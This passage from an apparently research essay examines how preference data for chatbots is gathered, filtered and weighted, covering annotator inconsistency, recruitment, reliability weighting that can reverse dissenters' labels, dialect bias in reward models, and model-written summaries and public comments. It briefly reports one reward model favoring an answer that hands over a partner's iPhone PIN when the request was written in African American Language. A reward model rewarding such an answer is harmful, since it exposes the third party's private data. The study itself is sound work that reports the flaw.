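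The most convincing evidence is a set of 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 were non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications rest on the researchers' own judgment of whether an item gave people anything to have a preference about. (Whether non-attitudes deserve any weight is a separate question, which comes up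 later.)

In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs of ratings were inconsistent by the 15-point standard. But the analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

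The researchers used a different measure to score each annotator's consistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by how much that person's ratings varied across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means their ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts.

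Race, sex, age, education, income and political views explained almost none of the differences in this ratio, and the researchers report a similar result for PRISM. They conclude that inconsistency can't be attributed to particular demographic groups. This is good evidence against large gaps in these datasets, but the PluriHarms analysis included only 97 annotators and could easily have missed gaps as small as the Dutch ones. For example, women's estimated ratio was 0.044 higher than men's, with a margin of error of about 0.047. After accounting for background characteristics, the standard deviation of annotators' ratios was about 0.09. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between men and women, a gap the size of the Dutch one (about a sixth of a standard deviation), or a gap several times larger.

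### Why paid annotators may differ from the public

Even a large study of annotators might miss gaps that exist in the public, because annotators aren't a random sample of it. Choi and colleagues compared their Dutch participants with students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who had done the same kind of task in a laboratory. The Berkeley group averaged 0.954 for consistency and the Dutch group 0.881, even though the Berkeley test was stricter, with 50 rounds instead of 25.

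Selection can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 80% of younger applicants and 60% of older applicants for annotation work are consistent enough to pass a screening test. Among those who pass, the two groups may be about equally consistent. An analysis of the finished dataset would then find no age gap, even though older applicants were twice as likely to be rejected. The next section therefore examines how developers actually recruit and screen annotators.

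Paid annotation also removes most nonresponse. People who wouldn't state an opinion to a pollster are presumably less likely to sign up for a job that consists of stating opinions, and those who do sign up get paid for answering. An annotation dataset can have no missing answers and still lack the people who say "don't know" in surveys.

### When the inconsistent annotators are the lenient ones

In PluriHarms, people's views about harm predicted how inconsistent they were, while demographics hardly did. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. The correlation between a person's inconsistency ratio and average harm rating was −0.65, so average ratings account for about 42% of the variation in the ratio.

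Discounting inconsistent annotators can therefore change what a system learns without disadvantaging any demographic group. For example, the consistent and inconsistent halves of a panel might contain the same mix of men and women, rich and poor, and old and young, while 60% of the consistent half and 36% of the inconsistent half consider a borderline prompt harmful. The whole panel would then judge the prompt acceptable by 52% to 48%. If the developers dropped the inconsistent half, the verdict would become "harmful" by 60% to 40%, and a chatbot trained on such verdicts would refuse more requests. An audit comparing demographic groups would show that each group's share of the votes was unchanged, but it would not show that the people who lost influence tended to be more lenient.

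Removing inconsistent annotators probably has a smaller effect than it first appears. The paper's abstract says that it shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Dropping the inconsistent half would move the whole panel's average by about 6.6 points. The earlier figure of 18.6% for flipped majority verdicts is probably too high as well. To get verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators from a pool and counted how many rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. Dropping just the inconsistent annotators would then flip about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a step that looks like routine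 data cleaning.

The inconsistent annotators may not hold more lenient views. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, that average will be lower than a careful annotator's and make her look lenient. Removing her would then correct an error without excluding a point of view. Ratings of harmless prompts could help settle this, because a lenient person would rate them as low as anyone else or lower, while a careless one would rate them too high.

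The ratio itself might also produce some of the correlation. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about drugs, ranging from mild to severe. The strict one rates all five between 90 and 100, while the lenient one gives the three mildest a 10 and the two most severe a 90. The lenient annotator's ratings vary much more within the theme, so her ratio can easily be higher, even if she is consistent in the ordinary sense and would give the same ratings again next week. She may be making finer distinctions than the strict annotator. Having the same people rate the same prompts a second time would show which of them change their minds.

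## Who labels the training data, and whose labels are kept

A person's preferences reach a pooled reward model only if a developer recruits her, shows her answers that differ in ways she cares about, and keeps her labels. Each step leaves some people out, often for reasons unrelated to how consistently they choose.

### Who gets recruited

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on labels from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives survey results for the 19 who replied. About 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and 17% were American. Three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and almost 90% had a university degree. OpenAI also surveyed 21 labelers for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they were more likely to be White and American than the InstructGPT group. So the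 mix of labelers could change a lot between projects at the same company.

Anthropic described its early labeling workforce in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About 30 "select" workers regularly got the high-priority tasks, and a larger pool worked less often. In the pool, 16% of survey respondents were 55 or older, but none of the select workers were. Roughly half of the select group came from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and were paid by the task, and half were freelancers paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person as the freelancers. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result implies that, in pooled training, the Mechanical Turk workers also had four to six times as much influence per person as the freelancers.

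Participation can be even more lopsided. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make chatbots misbehave, and about 50 of them produced around 80% of the attacks. Attacks aren't preference labels, but if preference comparisons were distributed similarly, about a sixth of the workers would have most of the influence.

All these figures are from 2022 or earlier, and the people who label for current chatbots may be quite different. Some newer public datasets do better. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a profile of the rater. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, with samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas, so that countries with many crowdworkers wouldn't dominate. The participants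 were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, rejects PRISM as a basis for country-specific models because PRISM leans heavily toward the West and its samples are too small.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of preference comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM, which gives a system more evidence of what each person wants. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. But the annotators came through a data-labeling platform, and balancing them by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't bring in people who would never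 sign up for one.

### What annotators get to choose from

Annotators can only express a preference between the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot only writes secular answers, comparing them can't reveal which of the two kinds a person would prefer.

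To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among several answers to everyday prompts, some written to reflect opposite values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from an emphasis on security to individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely within every country. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, and nearly all their answers fell on the secular and autonomous side. The models' range covered the preferences of 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional one 15% of the time on average.

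Training teaches a model little about a value when the answers annotators compare barely differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues relabeled PRISM as if every annotator always preferred the more traditional answer, and did the same for three other values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers with these new labels hardly changed, and reflected the chosen value better than the untuned models only about as often as chance. When the researchers instead had one model write four answers representing diverse values, this win rate rose to between 70 and 90%. A traditionalist can therefore be perfectly consistent and still be hard to read, because she is never given a choice that would reveal her preference.

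### When a model does the judging

Kirk and colleagues note that the high cost of human feedback encourages developers to simulate it with language models. A judging model then compares the answers, so developers don't need to recruit annotators. But that model was trained on human writing and often on earlier human labels, so the question of who was represented now applies to that older data.

The judge's instructions also matter. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues told a judge based on GPT-4o which value to look for, it picked the intended answer 80 to 91% of the time. So a model that rarely writes traditional answers can still recognize them. The judge may serve people well if its instructions name their values, but everyone else depends on its defaults.

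Developers could ask a judge to imitate particular groups. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had language models rate texts as people with specified demographic traits, and found moderate agreement with real people's ratings. This might help where a group has supplied few labels, but it would be least useful for people who differ from others in their group, because a demographic description leaves out those differences.

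### Screening people and discarding comparisons

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers before hiring them. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and researchers compared the results with their own. They aimed for at least 75% agreement on both tasks, but the cutoffs were soft, and they also considered how well candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites this as an example of "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' judgment on a larger scale. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The test makes sense for that purpose, but labels from people selected this way are weak evidence of what the public wants.

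Testing candidate labelers for agreement with the researchers can reject consistent people and accept inconsistent ones. Suppose one answer is plainly better in 60% of the test comparisons, and the other 40% are matters of taste. One candidate gets every clear case right and always answers the same way if asked again, but agrees with the researchers on only 30% of the matters of taste. Her overall agreement is 72%. If the cutoff is between 72% and 80%, she fails, while a careless candidate who matches the researchers 80% of the time on both kinds of comparison passes.

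Anthropic had a related problem when it asked workers to review each other's conversations. Its researchers found that workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to say which answer was better. They concluded that agreement was a poor guide to quality, and managed without sophisticated quality controls.

Developers also discard some comparisons from the labelers they accept. InstructGPT's developers encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker was unsure. Discarding these comparisons removes evidence that many people have no preference. Suppose 20 people prefer answer X, 10 prefer Y and 70 have no preference. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, X gets 55% and the fitted reward gap is about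 0.2. Without the ties, X gets 67% and the gap is about 0.7. X gets the higher reward in both cases, but the larger gap pushes the chatbot toward it more than three times as strongly.

The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out items on which the several people rating each answer disagreed strongly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recovered the individual ratings and examined the causes of disagreement in both HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. Annotators had diverging preferences on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to differences in taste or to ambiguous prompts. Length was a factor in about 40% of cases, and errors in the answers were a factor in 24% in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. These percentages are rough because the samples were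 small and the researchers only moderately agreed with each other about the causes. Still, they suggest that discarding contested items mostly removes real differences between people. Filtering out inconsistent annotators, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, is a different step that can also change verdicts.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Developers can also give annotators different weights instead of dropping them. The classic method, from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every question has one right answer. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator is right. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to the annotators who did better, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

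In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, someone who is right with probability q gets a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one good annotator outvotes five mediocre ones. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the method counts her "yes" as a "no".

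The corresponding model for preference data is the one described earlier, in which all annotators share one reward function and differ only in β. It works well when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a piece of code runs. If one annotator reliably spots the bug and another guesses, everyone benefits from giving the first annotator's labels more weight. Even an annotator who misreads the scale and always marks the worse answer as better provides useful information once the system reverses her labels.

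### The steady dissenter

Matters of taste are different. Suppose Dora picks the answer that the consensus disfavors in 90% of comparisons, and that the shared reward function always puts a gap of 1 between the two answers. The method looks for the β that makes sigmoid(β × 1) equal to 0.1, which is

β = ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2.

The table compares her with an annotator who agrees with the consensus 90% of the time and with one who answers by tossing a coin. The second column assumes that people answer independently each time they see a question.

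| | Picks the consensus answer | Gives the same answer twice | Fitted β | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 90% | 82% | 2.2 | Counted as given |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 | Ignored |
| Dora | 10% | 82% | −2.2 | Reversed |

Dora is as consistent as the conformist and slightly more consistent than Ana in the earlier example. The model also predicts Dora's and the conformist's choices equally well. But whenever Dora picks an answer, the system lowers that answer's score. If the developers rule out negative β values, hers is zero, like the majority's in the 40/60 example. The method rewards agreement with the majority, which is easy to mistake for consistency because both produce a high β.

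Reversal can overturn a majority. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators are conformists and 30 are like Dora. On a new question, the conformists split 36 to 34 in favor of Y, and all 30 dissenters also choose Y, giving it 66 votes. But since each person has a single β for all questions, the system moves the dissenters' votes to X, which wins 64 to 36. If the system had ignored the dissenters, Y would have won 36 to 34.

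Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method of this kind for training agents on feedback from several experts. It learns a shared reward function and a signed β for each expert, which they call trust. As with the earlier model that let β go negative, the data alone aren't enough to tell which side is right. The method follows the larger side, because all the rewards start at zero and every expert initially counts equally. Experts on the other side then get negative trust.

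The paper states that its method requires reliable experts to outnumber adversarial ones. When that held in synthetic tests, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed several alternatives on four simulated control tasks. Those tasks had a true goal, and the adversarial experts gave wrong answers. When people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion, there may be no true goal, and those treated as adversarial may not be wrong.

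*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison rather than each annotator. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, ½ ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Labels that match the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep their full weight. This would treat Dora better than a single negative β does, because the 10% of her labels that match the consensus would count as she gave them instead of being reversed.

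The method still needs mostly correct labels and a starting model that points in the right direction. In a test with a language model, performance didn't fall as the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30%, and it was better than with ordinary training on clean labels. But the labels were reversed deliberately, so the test doesn't show what happens to people who sincerely hold minority preferences. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect reversed labels. If the reward gap is 1 and correct and reversed labels are equally common, even a method given the true rewards would misjudge at least 27% of labels when it had only one label per comparison. At a gap of 3, the minimum is about 5%. Labels that strongly contradict the model are the easiest to identify as errors, but a person with very different values would also give such labels.

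People just like Dora seem to be rare. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a slope for each of 1,394 people in PRISM to measure how much their ratings rose with a shared reward model's score. Only one person's slope was negative. Raj's method pulls each slope toward the population average, which would hide some weaker dissenters, but this is still good evidence that few people reject the consensus across the board. Most participants presumably like accurate, well-written answers.

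A more plausible annotator dissents only on particular subjects. Suppose she agrees with the consensus 10% of the time on the fifth of prompts that touch on religion or politics and 90% of the time on the rest, or 74% overall. With a reward gap of 1 throughout, her fitted β is about 1.05, less than half the conformist's 2.2. She loses influence on cooking and computer code because of her views on religion. Checking for negative slopes would not detect this, because hers is positive, so Raj's finding can't rule it out. Estimating a separate β for each subject would restore her influence on cooking, but the system would again treat her as an adversary on religion.

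### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 opinion questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

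This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that value learners favor people whose preferences are easiest to read. In the surveys that Yildirim and Bulut combined, Americans with low incomes and little education were the most likely to give no opinion, yet they do well here. The seven models also ranked the income groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, but their rankings of ethnic groups were much less similar, at 0.3.

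However, the measure can favor groups whose answers are spread out. If a reward model has learned nothing about a question and scores all four answers equally, each gets 25%. On Yang's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, a group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% across the four ordered answers would score 0.83, while a group that splits 85, 10, 3 and 2% would score only 0.57. People who answer partly at random also spread their answers out, so an inconsistent group could match well without the model having learned anything about it. This bias toward spread-out answers could also explain why people with extreme views match poorly. Yang compared the models with survey respondents, not with the annotators who supplied the training labels, so the results can't show whether recruitment, screening or something else produced the pattern.

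Some research on bias in reward models doesn't measure how well the models capture what particular people prefer. Yang also tested whether the models prefer answers that stereotype the people mentioned in a prompt, and found that they sometimes do. A model could learn such a preference from annotators of any background. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for research abstracts from eight academic fields, treating the fields as occupational groups. All eight reward models tested gave some fields higher average scores than others. But a chatbot learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model adds two points to every answer about physics, the chatbot's answers about physics needn't change.

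Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and found that the models were mostly no less decisive where annotators disagreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Keeping every individual label instead of the majority verdict didn't solve the problem. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to favor one side of a divided population almost as firmly as if everyone agreed.

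It is less clear how much accuracy a group loses when it supplies little data. Xu and colleagues predicted individual ratings in five datasets, including one in which 17,172 annotators rated how toxic comments were. On that dataset, a model that used each annotator's identity and demographics, and had specialized components for different kinds of people, had lower error than every alternative in every demographic category. A general language model did better on a safety dataset where demographics hardly predicted the ratings. Recording who gave each label can therefore improve accuracy for many groups at once, but these comparisons between models don't show how quickly error grows as a group gets smaller.

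Kirk and colleagues measured what happens to people whom developers leave out. They repeatedly drew small panels from PRISM, let each panel choose its favorite of 21 chatbots, and calculated how highly other people had rated that chatbot. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to choose chatbots that other people rated lower than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. All-White panels' choices were slightly better for the population as a whole than those of representative panels but worse for people who weren't White, so developers who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

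## How dialect and fluency affect what the learner understands

Even if a developer recruits someone and keeps all her labels, the system may misread what she writes. Her clicks mean the same thing whatever dialect she speaks, but most people tell AI systems what they want in words, and a reward model has to read both the prompt and the answer to score the answer.

Before a reward model scores a text, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It may keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces, because developers derive the vocabulary from text in which the first spelling is far more common. A language model then interprets the pieces using what it learned in pretraining by predicting the next piece across an enormous body of text. It gets less training on dialects that rarely appear there. The reward model is built from this language model, so it can inherit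 these weaknesses, and its training on comparisons can add others.

Most of the research is on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Some researchers call it African American English or African American Vernacular English. It has its own grammar and pronunciation. In "What my partner iPhone PIN?", for instance, the missing "is" follows a regular pattern in the dialect.

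### Reward models make more mistakes on dialect text

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers translated all three into African American Language using software that applied ten grammar rules and ten rules that change spelling to match pronunciation. They counted how often each model gave the better answer the higher score.

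Every model did worse on the translated text. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. Guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over chance. Some of the mistakes could have serious consequences. One model favored the answer that refused when a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favored an answer that gave the PIN as 1234 when the same request was in African American Language.

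Part of the drop may come from the translation. Speakers of the dialect who checked the spelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model might do worse on sentences that no speaker would write.

The labels are a bigger limitation. They come from the original benchmark, which counted some answers as better because people had picked them and others because a stronger model had written them. Mire and colleagues assume that the better answer is still better after translation, but nobody asked speakers of African American Language which answer they would prefer. The 4-point loss reflects how well the models read the text, and doesn't show how well they have learned what speakers of the dialect value. If many speakers preferred different answers from the ones labeled better, the models might miss that too, and this test couldn't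 detect it.

This kind of accuracy gap needn't reduce anyone's influence, since pooled training counts every label equally. But it can harm dialect speakers later, because the reward model scores answers to their prompts less accurately, and the chatbot trained on those scores learns less well how to help them.

### The gap persists in newer models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, traced the problem through each step from tokenizer to reward model. Yang first checked whether the matched texts meant the same thing, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, rule-based translations into five dialects all scored above 0.98. Tweets in African American Language scored 0.92 against people's rewrites in standard English, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. The check is rough, because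 tweets scored 0.96, higher than the human rewrites, after software replaced about 5% of their characters at random.

Yang then gave eight language models 1,200 problems in programming, logic, math and planning, in both standard English and African American Language. All eight did worse in the dialect. When it could reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard English and 88.0% in African American Language, which means it gave about a third more wrong answers in the dialect. The other models' scores were 1.5 to 5.7 points lower in the dialect. The right answer to a math problem doesn't depend on who is asking, so this is again evidence that the models read the dialect less well, not evidence about values.

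*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports larger drops, of 7 to 20 points, for African American and Singaporean English on a benchmark of exam questions. But those figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the gap, because a model that got some of them right by luck will get a few of those wrong after any rewording.

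Tokenization does not appear to explain the accuracy gap, although tokenizers split African American Language into slightly more tokens per word. When Yang made nine models read text one character at a time, so that no dialect had an advantage in how its text was split, the gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Token counts also fail to explain the pattern across dialects. Yang found that Singaporean English takes fewer tokens than standard English, yet it is one of the two dialects with the steepest drops in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases*.

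Pretraining probably contributes to the gap. Before any training on human feedback, nine models all predicted African American Language less well than standard English. On average, the probability they gave the actual next token was about 1.75 times as high in standard English. Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't seem to account for the errors. Rewriting problems in African American Language lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typos, random capitals and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. But Yang didn't train any models, so the study can't show at what stage the gap arises. Tokenization might still impair what a model learns during training in ways that reading character by character afterward can't fix.

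### Which dialect reward models prefer

A reward model might also give an answer a lower score because of the dialect it is written in. The evidence for this is mixed. Mire and colleagues compared answers in mainstream English with versions of the same answers translated by rule into African American Language, and all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher on average. They also tested 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets. On these, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference.

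Mire and colleagues put more trust in the first result, because the human-written texts had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers. But if reward models tend to prefer originals to translations, that could also explain the results, even if the models had no preference between dialects. The mainstream text was the original and the dialect text was a translation in the first dataset, while the dialect text was the original in most of the second.

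Yang's results are also inconsistent. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to the same problem written in each dialect. Eight gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect, but the direction changed with the task. Averaged across models, scores were higher with standard English for programming problems and higher with African American Language for logic and planning. The differences were small. Like the gaps between academic fields that Song and colleagues found, they are differences between prompts, not between answers to the same prompt, so they needn't affect training. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test is more informative because it compares two answers to one prompt.

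The models consistently favor replies in mainstream English. All 17 of Mire and colleagues' reward models gave mainstream answers higher scores, even when the prompt was in African American Language. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar tendency in ordinary language models. After a passage in the dialect, all six models tested gave a standard-English continuation a higher probability than a dialect one. But in a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63% of the time.

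Whether this hurts dialect speakers depends on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language thought a chatbot that used the dialect was less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Preferences surely vary, but anyone who wants replies in the dialect is in the same position as the traditionalist who sees only secular answers.

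A language model that judges text may also rate the writer lower because of dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent and less articulate, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together. Preference comparisons also put two texts side by side, but the models in this study were rating traits such as politeness, not deciding whose wishes to follow. The amplification was also less consistent in other versions of Llama. The result would matter most for a system that ranks people's written requests against each other.

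### When a model writes the public's comments

Someone can write perfect standard English and still not argue the way an institution expects. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) argues that public consultations tend to favor formal reasoning over personal stories, and that institutions may ignore contributions that break their conventions. Language models could help by explaining official documents in simple words, or by turning a story into the kind of argument that officials take seriously. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) expresses a similar hope that AI will help people express positions they struggle to put into words.

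*DOCKET*, by Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt that models will do this well by default. Before a US federal agency finalizes a rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment. The researchers collected 42.3 million of these comments, then had language models comment on 558 draft rules and compared their comments with the human ones. The table shows how the arguments of one model, GPT-5-mini, differed from people's.

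| Type of argument | Share of human claims | Share of GPT-5-mini claims |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Moral or value-based | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The models also rarely opposed a rule outright. About 5% of their claims did, compared with 30% of people's.

Most of the models agreed least with labor unions. When GPT-5-mini and a human commenter addressed the same point, they took the same side 65% of the time if the commenter represented a government body and 48% if the commenter represented a union. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, but Spangher and colleagues report that the models disagreed with unions even more. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance more than the issues it raised, and GPT models' agreement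 with real union comments changed by only a few percentage points.

The models had no personal experience to report, so it isn't surprising that it nearly vanished. In the basic test they saw only the draft rule, with no accounts from nurses or warehouse workers. The experiment therefore shows what an agency would lose by asking a model to simulate the public, but not whether a model would ignore a nurse's story if it read one. When people use models as ghostwriters, a worker who mentions an injury in passing might end up submitting a comment about compliance deadlines, but the experiment didn't test this.

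### Who gets left out of summaries

Agencies and parliaments can also use models to summarize what people have said. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely this matched the original speech. This method catches errors that ordinary measures miss, such as attributing one speaker's position to another.

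The order in which people spoke mattered most. Two of the smaller models often left out speakers from the middle of a debate entirely, while GPT-5 showed little of this pattern. Summarizing each speech separately before combining the summaries helped, but telling the models to give everyone equal attention didn't. The same speech, delivered just as clearly, can therefore be easier or harder for a system to read depending on when it is given.

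Summaries were also less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, though the effect was smaller than that of speaking order. The gap remained when the models worked only from the Parliament's official English translations, so difficulty reading languages such as Estonian can't be the whole explanation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations themselves may have lost information, since translators often worked through a third language. The measurement could also be at fault, because the software that compares an English reconstruction with the original speech may work less well for rarer languages. The study is therefore better evidence about speaking order than about language.

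Summaries can leave out unusual opinions, however well they are written. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. A small model trained on people's ratings of summaries scored the results, and its scores correlated at only about 0.48 with human ratings, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A short summary also has to omit something, so a model may leave out a rare view without misreading it.

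Models can do better when developers train them for the task. Sharoff describes an experiment in which a Google DeepMind system drafted group statements for British participants, collected their criticisms and revised the drafts. Participants preferred these statements to those written by human mediators, and the revisions mentioned the minority's objections. Still, participants' views tended to move toward the majority position afterward.

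### The same content in more confident words

None of these studies shows whether a view gets more weight when it is stated fluently than when it is stated clumsily. In Baek and colleagues' chat logs, people who phrased their requests differently may also have wanted different things. To separate the effect of style from that of content, researchers have to rewrite the same content in different styles and see whether the outcome changes.

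In the closest test, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in four styles. Two versions imitated native and non-native academic English, and the other two sounded confident and hesitant. Six AI reviewers then scored each version on its own.

None of the six models significantly preferred native to non-native style, which counts against the idea that models simply reward polish. But both versions were grammatical and good enough to publish, and they differed mainly in range of vocabulary and sentence structure. The result therefore provides little evidence about how models treat someone who makes frequent errors, writes in a dialect or can't find the right word.

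Confidence had a much larger effect. The confident version got the higher score between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hesitant one, depending on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of the papers, and only the hesitant version for 3%. Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hesitation, since all six reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. However, the hesitant versions were extreme, with about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

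A hedge can also be part of the content. An author who writes that a method "may" work is claiming less than one who writes that it works, and a reviewer could reasonably respond to that. The same is true of preferences. Suppose one person writes that she would perhaps prefer the earlier train, and another writes that he definitely wants the later one. A system that chooses the later train may be right, because she may hardly care. But she may also hedge when she cares a great deal, and write that she would perhaps prefer not to miss her daughter's wedding. From one message, the system can't tell whether her preference is weak or she hedges out of habit.

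## How weak evidence turns into smaller benefits

A system with only weak evidence about what someone wants can still make a sensible guess by assuming that she is partly like everyone else. It pulls its estimate for each person toward the population average, and pulls harder when the evidence is weaker. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Pooled reward models can mistake noise for a weak preference, but a system that uses shrinkage need not. Even if it accurately estimates how noisy Ben's answers are and how much he cares, he can still benefit less than Ana, who cares just as much.

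### Pulling estimates toward the average

Suppose that a learner measures how much a person values an option, and that the measurement equals the real value plus a random error. The reliability of the measurement, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from real differences:

ρ = variance of real values / (variance of real values + variance of errors).

If real values and errors both follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

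best estimate = ρ × measured value + (1 − ρ) × average value.

Suppose people rate quiet train cars at 50 out of 100 on average, and both Ana's and Ben's answers point to a rating of 90. If ρ is 0.9 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, the learner's best estimate is 86 for Ana and 62 for Ben. It treats Ana as someone who loves quiet cars and Ben as a fairly typical passenger.

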